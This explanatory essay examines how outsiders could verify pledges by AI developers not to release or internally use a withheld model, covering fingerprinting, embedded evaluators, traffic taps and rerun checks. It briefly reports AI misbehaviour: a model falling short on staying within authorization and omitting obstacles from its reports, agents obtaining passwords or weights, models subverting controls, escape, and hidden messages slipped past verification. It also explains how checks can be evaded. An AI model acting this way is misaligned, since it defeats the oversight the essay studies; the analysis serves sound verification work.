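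For legislation, Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as the 14 days in Anthropic's voluntary version. During that time, a new model with significantly greater capabilities could not contribute to research on improving its successors. A real weakness of the 14 days is that they could overlap with testing a company would have done anyway, which would be harder with the longer period. A law could also set the definitions instead of leaving them to the developer. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and Tech Trenches fairly uses the line to criticize Anthropic's voluntary version.

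### The Accord and the promise Anthropic withdrew

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team should make sure this monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

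The Accord therefore covers training as well as deployment, but limits neither. It resembles a full-scope pledge only because it lets an outside auditor examine the controls on training. The auditor judges whether those controls work as intended, so a company could pass every audit while training and releasing models as fast as it liked.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States judged the Accord by that committee's standards. The binding security agreements it negotiates with companies must be effective, verifiable, and monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord, the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the former official would strike both words from a contract as unfalsifiable. "Will" appears only in a promise to meet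 regularly about standards. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because Republic World also quotes a closing statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. An outsider could check whether a company had announced an auditor and a board committee, but would then depend on what they chose to publish.

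Anthropic once had a stricter rule than any of these. Its public safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, barred it from training any system until it could be sure beforehand that its safeguards would be good enough. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". The replacement commits the company to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

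Outsiders could see the withdrawal because the policy was public, but they had never had much chance of checking compliance, since Anthropic itself decided what was adequate. In June the company said that it would favour a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Such a pause would need verification, because Anthropic would have no reason to stop until it could confirm that its competitors had. The November delay has no such condition, so it is easier to carry out, but Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

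### Who favours which scope

Elon Musk, whose company xAI signed the Accord, has taken the narrowest position. In September he endorsed Amodei's call to pace the frontier. According to Outlook India's paraphrase, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from public deployment. That amounts to a release pledge, which would not cover the internal use that METR and Apollo Research warn about.

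Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed nearly the reverse in June, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced. Under his proposal, the laboratory with the top-ranked model would have to give everyone else access to it and could not use it for its own frontier research. Howard argued that the frontier then could not advance, "by definition", and that no company would gain a dangerous advantage in power. He does not want to slow AI's self-improvement himself, but he argued that companies which say they do should begin by restraining themselves.

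The proposal's commitment to provide access is very easy to verify, since anyone refused access could complain, but its internal-use pledge is as hard to verify as any other. Its claim about the frontier is also wrong, because rivals could advance the frontier by using the leader's model to build a better one. A leader could also avoid the rule by keeping its strongest model off the rankings.

Amodei's position lies between a release pledge and a halt to training. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Yet the law he outlined in November would let regulators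 block a particular model's training, internal use or release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likewise said that pacing does not mean stopping, but that progress should be slower than it could be.

Amodei has also ranked possible international agreements by how feasible he thinks they are, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He puts a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, first. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, followed by a speed limit on self-improvement and then a substantial limit on the overall rate of development. This order runs roughly from use back to training. It ranks what governments might sign, and a ranking by ease of checking could be very different, because forbidden use needs far fewer chips than frontier training.

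On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Tech Trenches points out that they set no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. A limit on capability would have to cover training and evaluation as well as deployment, because training produces the capability and evaluation measures it.

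Others want a prohibition. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, published a draft international agreement in 2025 that would cap the computation used in training and track AI chips, but let people keep using existing AI services. Rodriguez likewise says that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and ChatGPT would still work. The institute would start with training because, it argues, a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous as soon as it exists. The model might escape, or someone might steal its weights, before its developer had decided whether to deploy it.

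## Checking that a model has not been released

A verifier who monitored only the market and not training would have an advantage, because a company that wants to earn money from a model has to let customers use it. The company must advertise the model, set a price and answer requests from strangers, so the verifier needs only an ordinary paid account. The verifier never enters a laboratory or sees weights, training data or research plans, so the developer cannot object that the check would expose its secrets. A disguised mass release would also be hard to hide. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost*, and many of them would notice a sudden jump in its abilities.

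This is the strongest argument for a deployment-only pledge, and it is largely right about products on open sale. But an account shows the verifier a product name, which may not identify a model. GPT-5 was a single product in ChatGPT, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that sent each question to one of several models. A version number may not identify a model either. OpenAI unveiled a cheaper model called GPT-6.1 Sol just after dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, and the shared number does not mean they are the same model. The verifier therefore has to recognise a model by how it behaves.

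### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one model gives many different answers to the same question. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses the spread of those answers to identify the model. The verifier sends the same set of prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then tests whether a single model could plausibly have produced both sets of answers.

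The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues line up two answers to the same prompt and take the share of positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word) or the same character. Let A be the average similarity between two answers from the reference, B the average between two answers from the service, and C the average between one answer from each. The test computes

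A + B − 2C

which is near zero if the two sources behave alike and grows as they diverge. If answers from the same source agree at 30% of positions and answers from different sources agree at 28.5%, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.57 = 0.03. To learn whether chance could produce a gap that large, the verifier can shuffle all the answers into two random piles, repeat the calculation many times, and see how often the shuffled piles score higher.

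Gao and colleagues first tried this on five open models that they had altered in ways a provider might, for instance by rounding the weights to fewer digits to save money or by adding a hidden statistical watermark to the text. They prompted the models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real alteration) was 77.4%. It was much weaker against the mildest rounding. When they swapped in a different model, the test nearly always detected the swap, except between closely related models such as two generations of Meta's Llama, where it succeeded about 75% of the time.

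The researchers then bought answers from 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses where software sends requests. Nine companies ran these endpoints in the summer of 2024 and said each one served one of four Llama models. Meta had published the models' weights, so the researchers could make their own reference for comparison. Eleven of the 31 endpoints did not match it. With the false-alarm rate now set at 1%, chance alone would produce fewer than one mismatch on average. Each test cost less than a dollar.

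A mismatch does not prove that a company substituted another model, since rounding or a software fault can also cause one. But some of the mismatches were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from Meta's weights by 0.03, about as much as that model differs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Gao and colleagues wanted to catch providers that advertise one model and serve another, so their test looks for a mismatch. A verifier checking for a secretly released model would need to find a match, which a developer can easily prevent. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples for only 42 small updates, and the test could tell the result from the original more than half the time. This worked even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were encyclopedia text. A developer could fine-tune a withheld model just as briefly,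 release it with little or no loss of ability, and truthfully report that the public service does not match the model it promised to hold back.

The method is therefore better at confirming that a service still runs the model its operator declared, though even then a pass is modest evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to resellers of closed models and cautions that passing does not certify that a reseller serves the model it claims to, because the test covers only the answers the auditor sampled.

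### Fingerprints from one-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) fingerprints a model using only a one-word answer to each question. When models are asked for a random number between 1 and 100, their answers are far from random. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. Bruckner gave 165 models ten tasks of this kind (such as picking a colour, picking a city or flipping a coin) in four languages, usually 30 times each. A model's fingerprint is the table of its most common answers. The 326,047 responses cost $34.44 in total.

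Bruckner measured the distance between two fingerprints on a scale from 0, for identical distributions of answers, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. Two halves of one model's answers were typically 0.140 apart, and answers from two different models were typically 0.463 apart. At the cut-off where the two error rates are equal, a verifier will wrongly reject 7.3% of true matches and accept 7.3% of false ones. Using only eight of the 40 combinations of task and language, or about 120 questions, raises both error rates to 10.6%.

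These rates are good enough for checking one suspicious service, but not for searching the whole market. A verifier who compared a withheld model with 1,000 unrelated services would get about 73 false matches.

Unlike the equality test, the fingerprint has already matched a model sold under an unfamiliar name to a known model. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open Qwen model, as close as two samples of the same model usually are. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. A verifier would hope for the same result if a developer sold a withheld model under a new name without altering it.

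The host can also affect the result. GPT-4 served through Microsoft's Azure was 0.392 from GPT-4 served by OpenAI, only slightly less than the typical distance between different models. Bruckner also had to exclude any model that always reasons before it answers, because the hidden reasoning changes how it arrives at the word. This is a more serious limitation for a pledge about leading models. Some flagship services used 40 to 60 tokens to produce a single visible word. *Real Money, Fake Models* applied equality testing to GPT-5, so longer answers may be better evidence for such models.

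An operator can also try to recognise the verifier's questions and handle them differently from other questions. Bruckner expects this to be difficult if the questions are everyday ones, because a verifier can reword them endlessly, but left the experiment on rewording for later.

### A reference for a model nobody has seen

Both methods compare a service with a reference the verifier already has. The Llama audit was possible because Meta had published the model's weights. For closed models such as GPT-5, *Real Money, Fake Models* used the developer's official service as the reference, which makes sense for checking a reseller but does not help in checking the developer. A withheld model has no official service, so no outsider can collect its answers.

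The verifier could instead investigate whenever a service no longer matches any known model. But every legitimate update would also trigger an investigation. If the developer registered a reference for every model it serves, a mismatch would suggest that it was serving an unregistered model. The verifier would still have to decide whether each newly registered model is the withheld one.

The remedy is for the developer to deposit a record that identifies the withheld model when its training ends. This could be a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the weights that doesn't reveal them but prevents the developer from presenting different weights in a dispute. However, a verifier cannot compare the code with a chatbot's answers, and changing a single weight changes the whole code. The developer could instead deposit a behavioural fingerprint, such as 1,200 one-word answers from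 the model, which the verifier can compare with answers from any public service and which reveals very little about what the model can do.

A fingerprint is useful only if it comes from the right model. A dishonest developer could run the questions on an older system and deposit those answers, so an inspector would have to watch the developer load the committed weights and generate the answers. The developer would also see the questions, and could later program its public service to send them to a different model. The verifier could respond by depositing answers to thousands of questions and using a few at a time. Holding a sealed copy of the weights would be safer, because the inspector could then ask new questions, but few developers would agree to it. With the operator's help, a verifier could also check individual outputs against a trusted copy. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues,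 2025) does this by fixing the random numbers used to generate each answer.

To check that a model has not been released, a verifier needs information going back to the end of training. The developer has to disclose that the model exists and when its training finished, and let someone watch it run. The developer does not have to reveal its data or methods or accept limits on them, so the pledge still restricts only deployment, even though verifying it involves more than deployment.

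How much the verifier must know about training depends on what the pledge covers. For a single named model, one deposit may be enough. If the developer promises not to release *any* model above some level of ability, it must make a deposit for every such model, and the verifier must know about all the large training runs to discover any that the developer left out. Any deposit also goes out of date as soon as the developer resumes training.

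### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The release broke no promise, and the company had already said it planned to reuse the withheld model's base. But if OpenAI had pledged to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and every lightly changed version of it, the company would have needed to prove that GPT-6.2 Astra was not one of those versions.

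The public evidence could not have shown how much GPT-6.2 Astra differs from the withheld model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra that customers had used. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost. That is a clear improvement over GPT-6 Astra, but the withheld model may have had some of the same gains.

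Similar faults in GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are weak evidence that one was built from the other, because models that one company trains by similar methods can easily share a weakness. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to the official safety document that Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The dates are no more informative. Two months is enough time for either a light adjustment or extensive retraining, and OpenAI had also paused some training in the meantime.

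A deposited fingerprint of GPT-6.1 Astra would have helped only if GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it closely, in which case OpenAI would have had to explain the match. A mismatch would have proved little, because the equality test can detect even a small fine-tune. The distance between fingerprints is also generally a poor guide to the amount of retraining. Bruckner found that one of the Nemotron models, which Nvidia built from Llama 3.3, gave answers closer to Qwen's than to any Llama's, because heavy post-training had overwritten the traces of its origin. Conversely, models that a company trained separately from the same base may look alike.

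The deciding evidence would be the new model's training history. OpenAI could have pre-trained a new base, repeated the post-training on the old base, or continued training from the finished weights of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its stated plan to reuse the base fits either of the last two. To tell them apart, an inspector would want commitments to the weights at regular points during training, records of the data and computing used between those points, and the chance to rerun a sample of the training steps. Comparing the two models' final weights would be quicker, and a very small difference would be strong evidence that OpenAI had changed Astra only lightly. If the difference were large, the inspector would still need the records to learn where training began.

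The parties would also have to agree on what "lightly changed" means. A pledge covering only the exact weights is easy to check against a commitment but also easy to evade. A pledge covering every model descended from those weights is much stricter, and might stop a developer from releasing a version it had properly repaired. The pledge could instead allow release of a descendant after a minimum amount of further training, but a developer could meet any minimum with training that changes nothing important. The most sensible rule would probably allow release only if the developer had fixed the fault that led it to withhold the original model. Applying that rule means testing the new model, so the verifier would need access to evaluations as well as training records.

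### What stays out of sight

The methods described so far work only if the verifier can send questions to the service, but a secret customer's service has no public address. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that private deployments, in which the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits, are common in finance, healthcare and government. Only the customer could collect answers for a fingerprint, and a customer who has agreed to keep the arrangement secret has no reason to do so. Even a willing customer would have limited means, because none of the cryptographic and hardware protections against a dishonest provider that the paper surveys works without the provider's cooperation.

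A verifier with an ordinary account might also be unable to see every version of a publicly sold model. For example, OpenAI planned to give only a small group with separate approval a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. Whether such limited access breaks a release pledge depends on how the parties defined release, but they can't judge that unless they know the access exists.

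Government use is even harder to detect. An agency can run a model on a classified network, and its staff may face prosecution if they reveal it. In an agreement between rival states, the government that gave the pledge could itself be secretly using the model, and it would have the power to keep its developers quiet.

Stolen weights pose a different problem for market monitoring, because the developer may have kept its promise. A deposited fingerprint could expose the theft if the thief openly sold access to the unaltered model, but the verifier would have nothing to sample if the thief used it privately. The thief could also be an AI system, since OpenAI lists research agents obtaining passwords or model weights among the risks from GPT-6.2 Astra. A pledge would have to specify whether such a theft counts as a breach by the developer, which might learn of it only after others do.

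## Checking that a model is not in internal use

Outsiders may never notice when a company's engineers start using a model it promised to leave idle. The company doesn't announce or price the model, and a verifier has no account to query it with. Checking an internal-use pledge therefore depends on access that the developer grants or a government compels. The verifier can send people to work inside the company, or collect records of what the company's chips computed and rerun a sample of the computations. Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators in late 2026, but record-based checks are still being designed and piloted.

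### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company. In September 2026, Amodei proposed them as the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. According to The Indian Express, Amodei said they would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of internal risk teams.

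With that access, an evaluator could check an internal-use pledge by looking up which accounts can query the model, reading the logs of the service that runs it, searching message channels for its name, and asking engineers what they use. The evaluator could also find out what a computation was for, which is hard to determine from a chip. For example, if the logs show 3,000 requests in one day, the engineer who sent them can explain that they were a test of the model's hacking ability and produce the scores.

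Companies already collect some relevant evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on an internal survey of model use and on monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR had seen some of the non-public evidence behind the report. A survey depends on honest answers, though, and faster research can have many causes, so it is only a weak sign of a broken pledge.

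METR's researchers at Anthropic have laptops, dedicated office space and the internal tools that employees use every day, according to El Badil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Anthropic has encouraged employees to be as open with them as with colleagues. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluator, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's published findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can ask METR to remove kinds of information specified in advance, such as sensitive customer data, but METR may tell readers that something was removed.

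Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent, but the AI version is much smaller. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process, whereas METR has six people at Anthropic. Krell expects them to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents. METR is also at Anthropic by invitation, without the legal powers that support bank supervisors. Amodei's November outline for legislation would instead make embedded evaluators mandatory, and Common Dreams reports that it would also require a risk assessment before a company deploys an advanced model internally.

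Payment is another difficulty. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. The rule is sensible for anyone checking a pledge, since a firm that sells a developer's products has a reason not to embarrass it.

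### OpenAI's narrower arrangement

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved during training).

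Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks the access is nothing like an employee's. The engagements are short pilots, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessing team. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

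None of these assessments would check an internal-use pledge. Apollo's comes closest. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI, and one of the claims they will assess is that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use. That claim presupposes that OpenAI uses the models internally. Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company, the ones such a pledge would most likely cover.

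Apollo's terms also allow it to publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that her team had used a withheld model last month. If OpenAI declined to attest to this and Apollo found no trace of it in the records, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

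Employees also have to feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to Zvi, had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed the researchers' account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

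It is unclear from the public evidence why OpenAI dismissed them. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, an employee who knows of a broken pledge now has reason to wonder which disclosures to an assessor might count as mishandling information. A written guarantee covering anything an employee tells an assessor about compliance would remove much of that doubt. Without one, interviews in which nobody reports a violation are weak evidence of compliance.

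Even when employees cooperate, investigators need enough time. Mother Jones reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total, and delegated much of its analysis to AI agents whose judgement it considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A few engineers quietly using a withheld model would leave far less evidence than that incident did, since it involved more than a thousand agents.

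### Recording what the chips compute

An evaluator who reads a company's logs trusts the software that wrote them. Rival governments would not rely on each other's logs and would hesitate to let foreign inspectors read their secrets. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that people remember what they see, but programmers can write inspection software that keeps only what it needs.

The most detailed published plan for such checks is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It works as follows:

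1. The parties draw a perimeter around a group of chips and route all communication with the outside through monitored cables. For inference, a group can be as small as a few hundred chips.
2. A splitter in each optical cable sends a copy of the signal to a network tap. This simple device computes cryptographic commitments to successive batches of traffic without interpreting them.
3. The tap sends the commitments to both parties. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap has leaked nothing else.
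4. The prover keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest of what it contains, for example "an answer to request 228".
5. Later, the verifier picks commitments at random, and the prover loads the matching traffic into isolated computers inside its own building.
6. These computers check the traffic against the commitments, rerun the claimed computation, and establish which model produced the answer and whether the rules allow it.
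7. If the computers agree, they release a short verdict to both parties.

If the prover can't supply data that matches a commitment, it fails the check outright. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different answer, the parties investigate, because the cause could be a technical fault. If the isolated computers produce conflicting results, they release no verdict and the parties investigate.

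Cankaya avoids any chip that both sides would have to trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing how chemical impurities are distributed in it, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The prover, the verifier and a third party therefore each supply a computer they trust. The only parts both sides must be able to inspect are simple ones such as the splitters, which can be little more than two glass fibres fused together.

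Small, secure computers are too slow to rerun a large model, so the verifier's computer passes the inputs to a fast but untrusted processor. The verifier's computer withholds the answer the prover claimed so that a compromised processor cannot copy it.

Network taps are ordinary equipment. Deutsche Börse, for instance, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to tap, timestamp and capture the traffic on its stock-exchange network. In AI verification, however, the network's owner may want the tap to produce a misleading record, and the tap's maker may want to steal the owner's secrets.

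### Rerunning an answer when repeated runs differ

A model can answer the same question differently even when nobody has cheated. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers set a Qwen model to always choose the most likely next word, gave it the same input 1,000 times, and got 80 different outputs.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only four significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001. A model's answer depends on a huge number of additions, and their order varies with the type of chip and with how many other requests the chip is processing.

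Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", to tolerate these differences but catch larger ones. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value from which anyone with the same software can reproduce them. The verifier takes the prover's seed, runs the question and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the declared model, and calculates for each token

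(highest total in the rerun) − (total for the token the prover reported)

The result is zero if both sides picked the same token, as they did more than 98% of the time in the experiments. Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.51 for "river" and 5.50 for "stream", and the prover reported "stream". The gap of 0.01 is probably rounding. If the total for "stream" had been 2.30, the gap of 3.21 would be hard to explain as rounding. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens, since a single one proves little. Rerunning also takes less computing time than the original work, because a model can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one.

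The researchers tested three open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and generated about a million tokens in each configuration. They altered the models in ways a provider might, either to save money or by mistake. When they compressed the weights to four bits each, 300 tokens of output were enough to distinguish the altered model from the original almost perfectly. A subtler change, compressing the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

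The test was weaker when the honest runs came from different kinds of hardware. When the 30-billion-parameter model ran on a mix of A100 and H200 chips, the standard version of the test missed a slight increase in the randomness setting. It detected the same increase within a few thousand tokens when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the prover.

These experiments kept the same underlying model, whereas a developer breaking an internal-use pledge would run a withheld model and declare a permitted one. This substitution should usually be easier to detect, because two different models disagree far more often than two copies of the same one. Detection would be harder if the withheld model were only a lightly fine-tuned version of the permitted one, a case the experiments did not include.

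A faster variant, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed snapshots of the numbers inside the model as it runs, and can detect four-bit compression from two tokens. It works well against a provider that wants to save money, because forging the snapshots requires running the full model. It is a poor check on internal use, because a developer could write an answer with the withheld model, run the finished text through a permitted model, and submit the permitted model's snapshots. This takes extra computing time, which a developer trying to hide a breach may accept. The token test would detect the substitution, because the permitted model would rarely have chosen the same words with the same random numbers. The parties should still fix the random seeds in advance, so that the developer can't search for seeds that would pass the test.

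Any tolerance for rounding also leaves room for hidden messages, because a dishonest system can choose among the tokens that the test would accept. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, limited the hidden information to under 0.5% of a 30-billion-parameter model's output. By their estimate, this would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from one day to more than 200. The limit protects weights well but is less useful against secret use, because text takes up so little data. If a cluster sent out a gigabyte of text a day, 0.5% would be five megabytes, or roughly 800,000 words.

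Cankaya would remove the tolerance. If the prover records the exact weights, the chip type, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together, the verifier can reproduce the original rounding exactly. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the prover has little extra to record. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay for a model with four billion parameters, using software not yet optimised for speed.

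### From a forbidden model to a list of approved ones

As with release, a developer can evade a promise about one named model by briefly fine-tuning that model. The verifier may also have no copy of the model to compare with.

An approved-model list solves both problems. The parties agree on which models may run on the monitored chips, and the developer deposits a cryptographic commitment to the exact weights of each. The verifier then checks that only listed models are used, instead of checking that nobody uses model X. For each answer it samples, it asks the developer which listed model produced the answer and reruns that model. If the rerun doesn't reproduce the answer and a technical fault is not to blame, the developer has broken the rule, whatever it calls the model it ran. The verifier doesn't have to recognise model X, and the rule also excludes fine-tuned copies of X because they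 aren't on the list either.

Cankaya includes such a list among the sample rules for a treaty, and applies it to models that only a developer's own staff use. How a model gets onto the list is a separate question. The list itself needs commitments only for the models on it, but the sample rules also require developers to report models during training and to commit to every checkpoint, which goes well beyond a deployment-only pledge.

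However, a deployment-only pledge lets the developer keep testing and training model X, and both involve running it. The records would then contain many legitimate answers from an unlisted model. The developer would have to label these in the manifest as tests or training, and the verifier would have to open a sample to check whether the questions belonged to a declared test or the answers were used in a weight update. The pledge would not limit testing or training, but the developer would have to open some of its records of them. Confining unlisted models to a few designated clusters would reduce the intrusion, because any unlisted model found elsewhere would be a violation.

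A list also can't distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of the same model. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, allows safety research with a new model but not research to make future models more capable. Checking this requires reading the model's answers and judging their purpose. Cankaya considers secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect, and suggests having AI inspectors read the sampled records inside the isolated computers and release only a verdict. Developers still have to make such inspectors resistant to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in the records to mislead them.

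### How many records to check

The verifier doesn't need to rerun everything. Suppose a share f of the recorded work breaks the rule, and the verifier picks n records at random. Each pick misses the forbidden work with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − f)^n

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one violation, the verifier needs to check 459 randomly chosen records if 1% of all records break the rule, or 4,603 if 0.1% do. These numbers barely depend on the total number of records, so sampling is practical even for very large companies.

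Internal use is hard to detect because f, the fraction of requests that go to the withheld model, can be tiny. Cankaya uses the example of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answering about 17 billion requests a day. Suppose 100 engineers secretly use a withheld model there, each sending 10,000 requests a day through automated agents. Their million requests make up about 0.006% of the total, and catching them within a day with 99% probability would take around 78,000 checks. If they continued for a month, about 2,600 checks a day would give the same probability of catching them by the end of it.

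The verifier could make do with far fewer checks by sampling internal requests separately. If the company's staff sent 50 million requests a day, the same million would be 2% of them, and 228 checks would be enough. The engineers might respond by disguising their requests as customer traffic, so the verifier would have to sample customer traffic too.

The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a violation when it encounters one. If it does so only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many checks. False alarms are a bigger problem. Karvonen and colleagues measured DiFR's performance at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, 459 independent checks on an honest developer would have a 99% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The verifier would need a stricter threshold, longer answers or exact replay before accusing anyone.

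Most importantly, the arithmetic holds only if every computation left a record. If the engineers run the withheld model on chips that no tap covers, no number of checks will find their requests.

### Checking records without reading them

The recorded traffic contains customers' messages, trade secrets and researchers' ideas. Harack describes privacy-preserving techniques in which one party runs agreed code on its own data, and the other receives only the result and evidence that the right code ran on the right data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version in which each side had data to hide from the other. The verifier may need this protection too, because a developer that knows the details of a test can prepare for it.

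Such demonstrations depend on technology like confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps a computation secret. Recent Nvidia chips support it. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For such cases, Harack suggests combining cryptographic commitments with a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Cankaya prefers to keep the checking computers inside each of the prover's buildings, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. But using more sites creates more places where the verifier's equipment could leak something.

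With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier's equipment would not need to handle the data. This is a mathematical proof that a computation produced a certain result, and it reveals nothing about the private inputs. Karvonen and colleagues consider the method impractical, citing an estimate that proving one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. Cankaya is more optimistic, partly because Cankaya assumes one 803-second proof for the whole finished text, while the 18-day estimate assumes a separate 803-second proof for every token.

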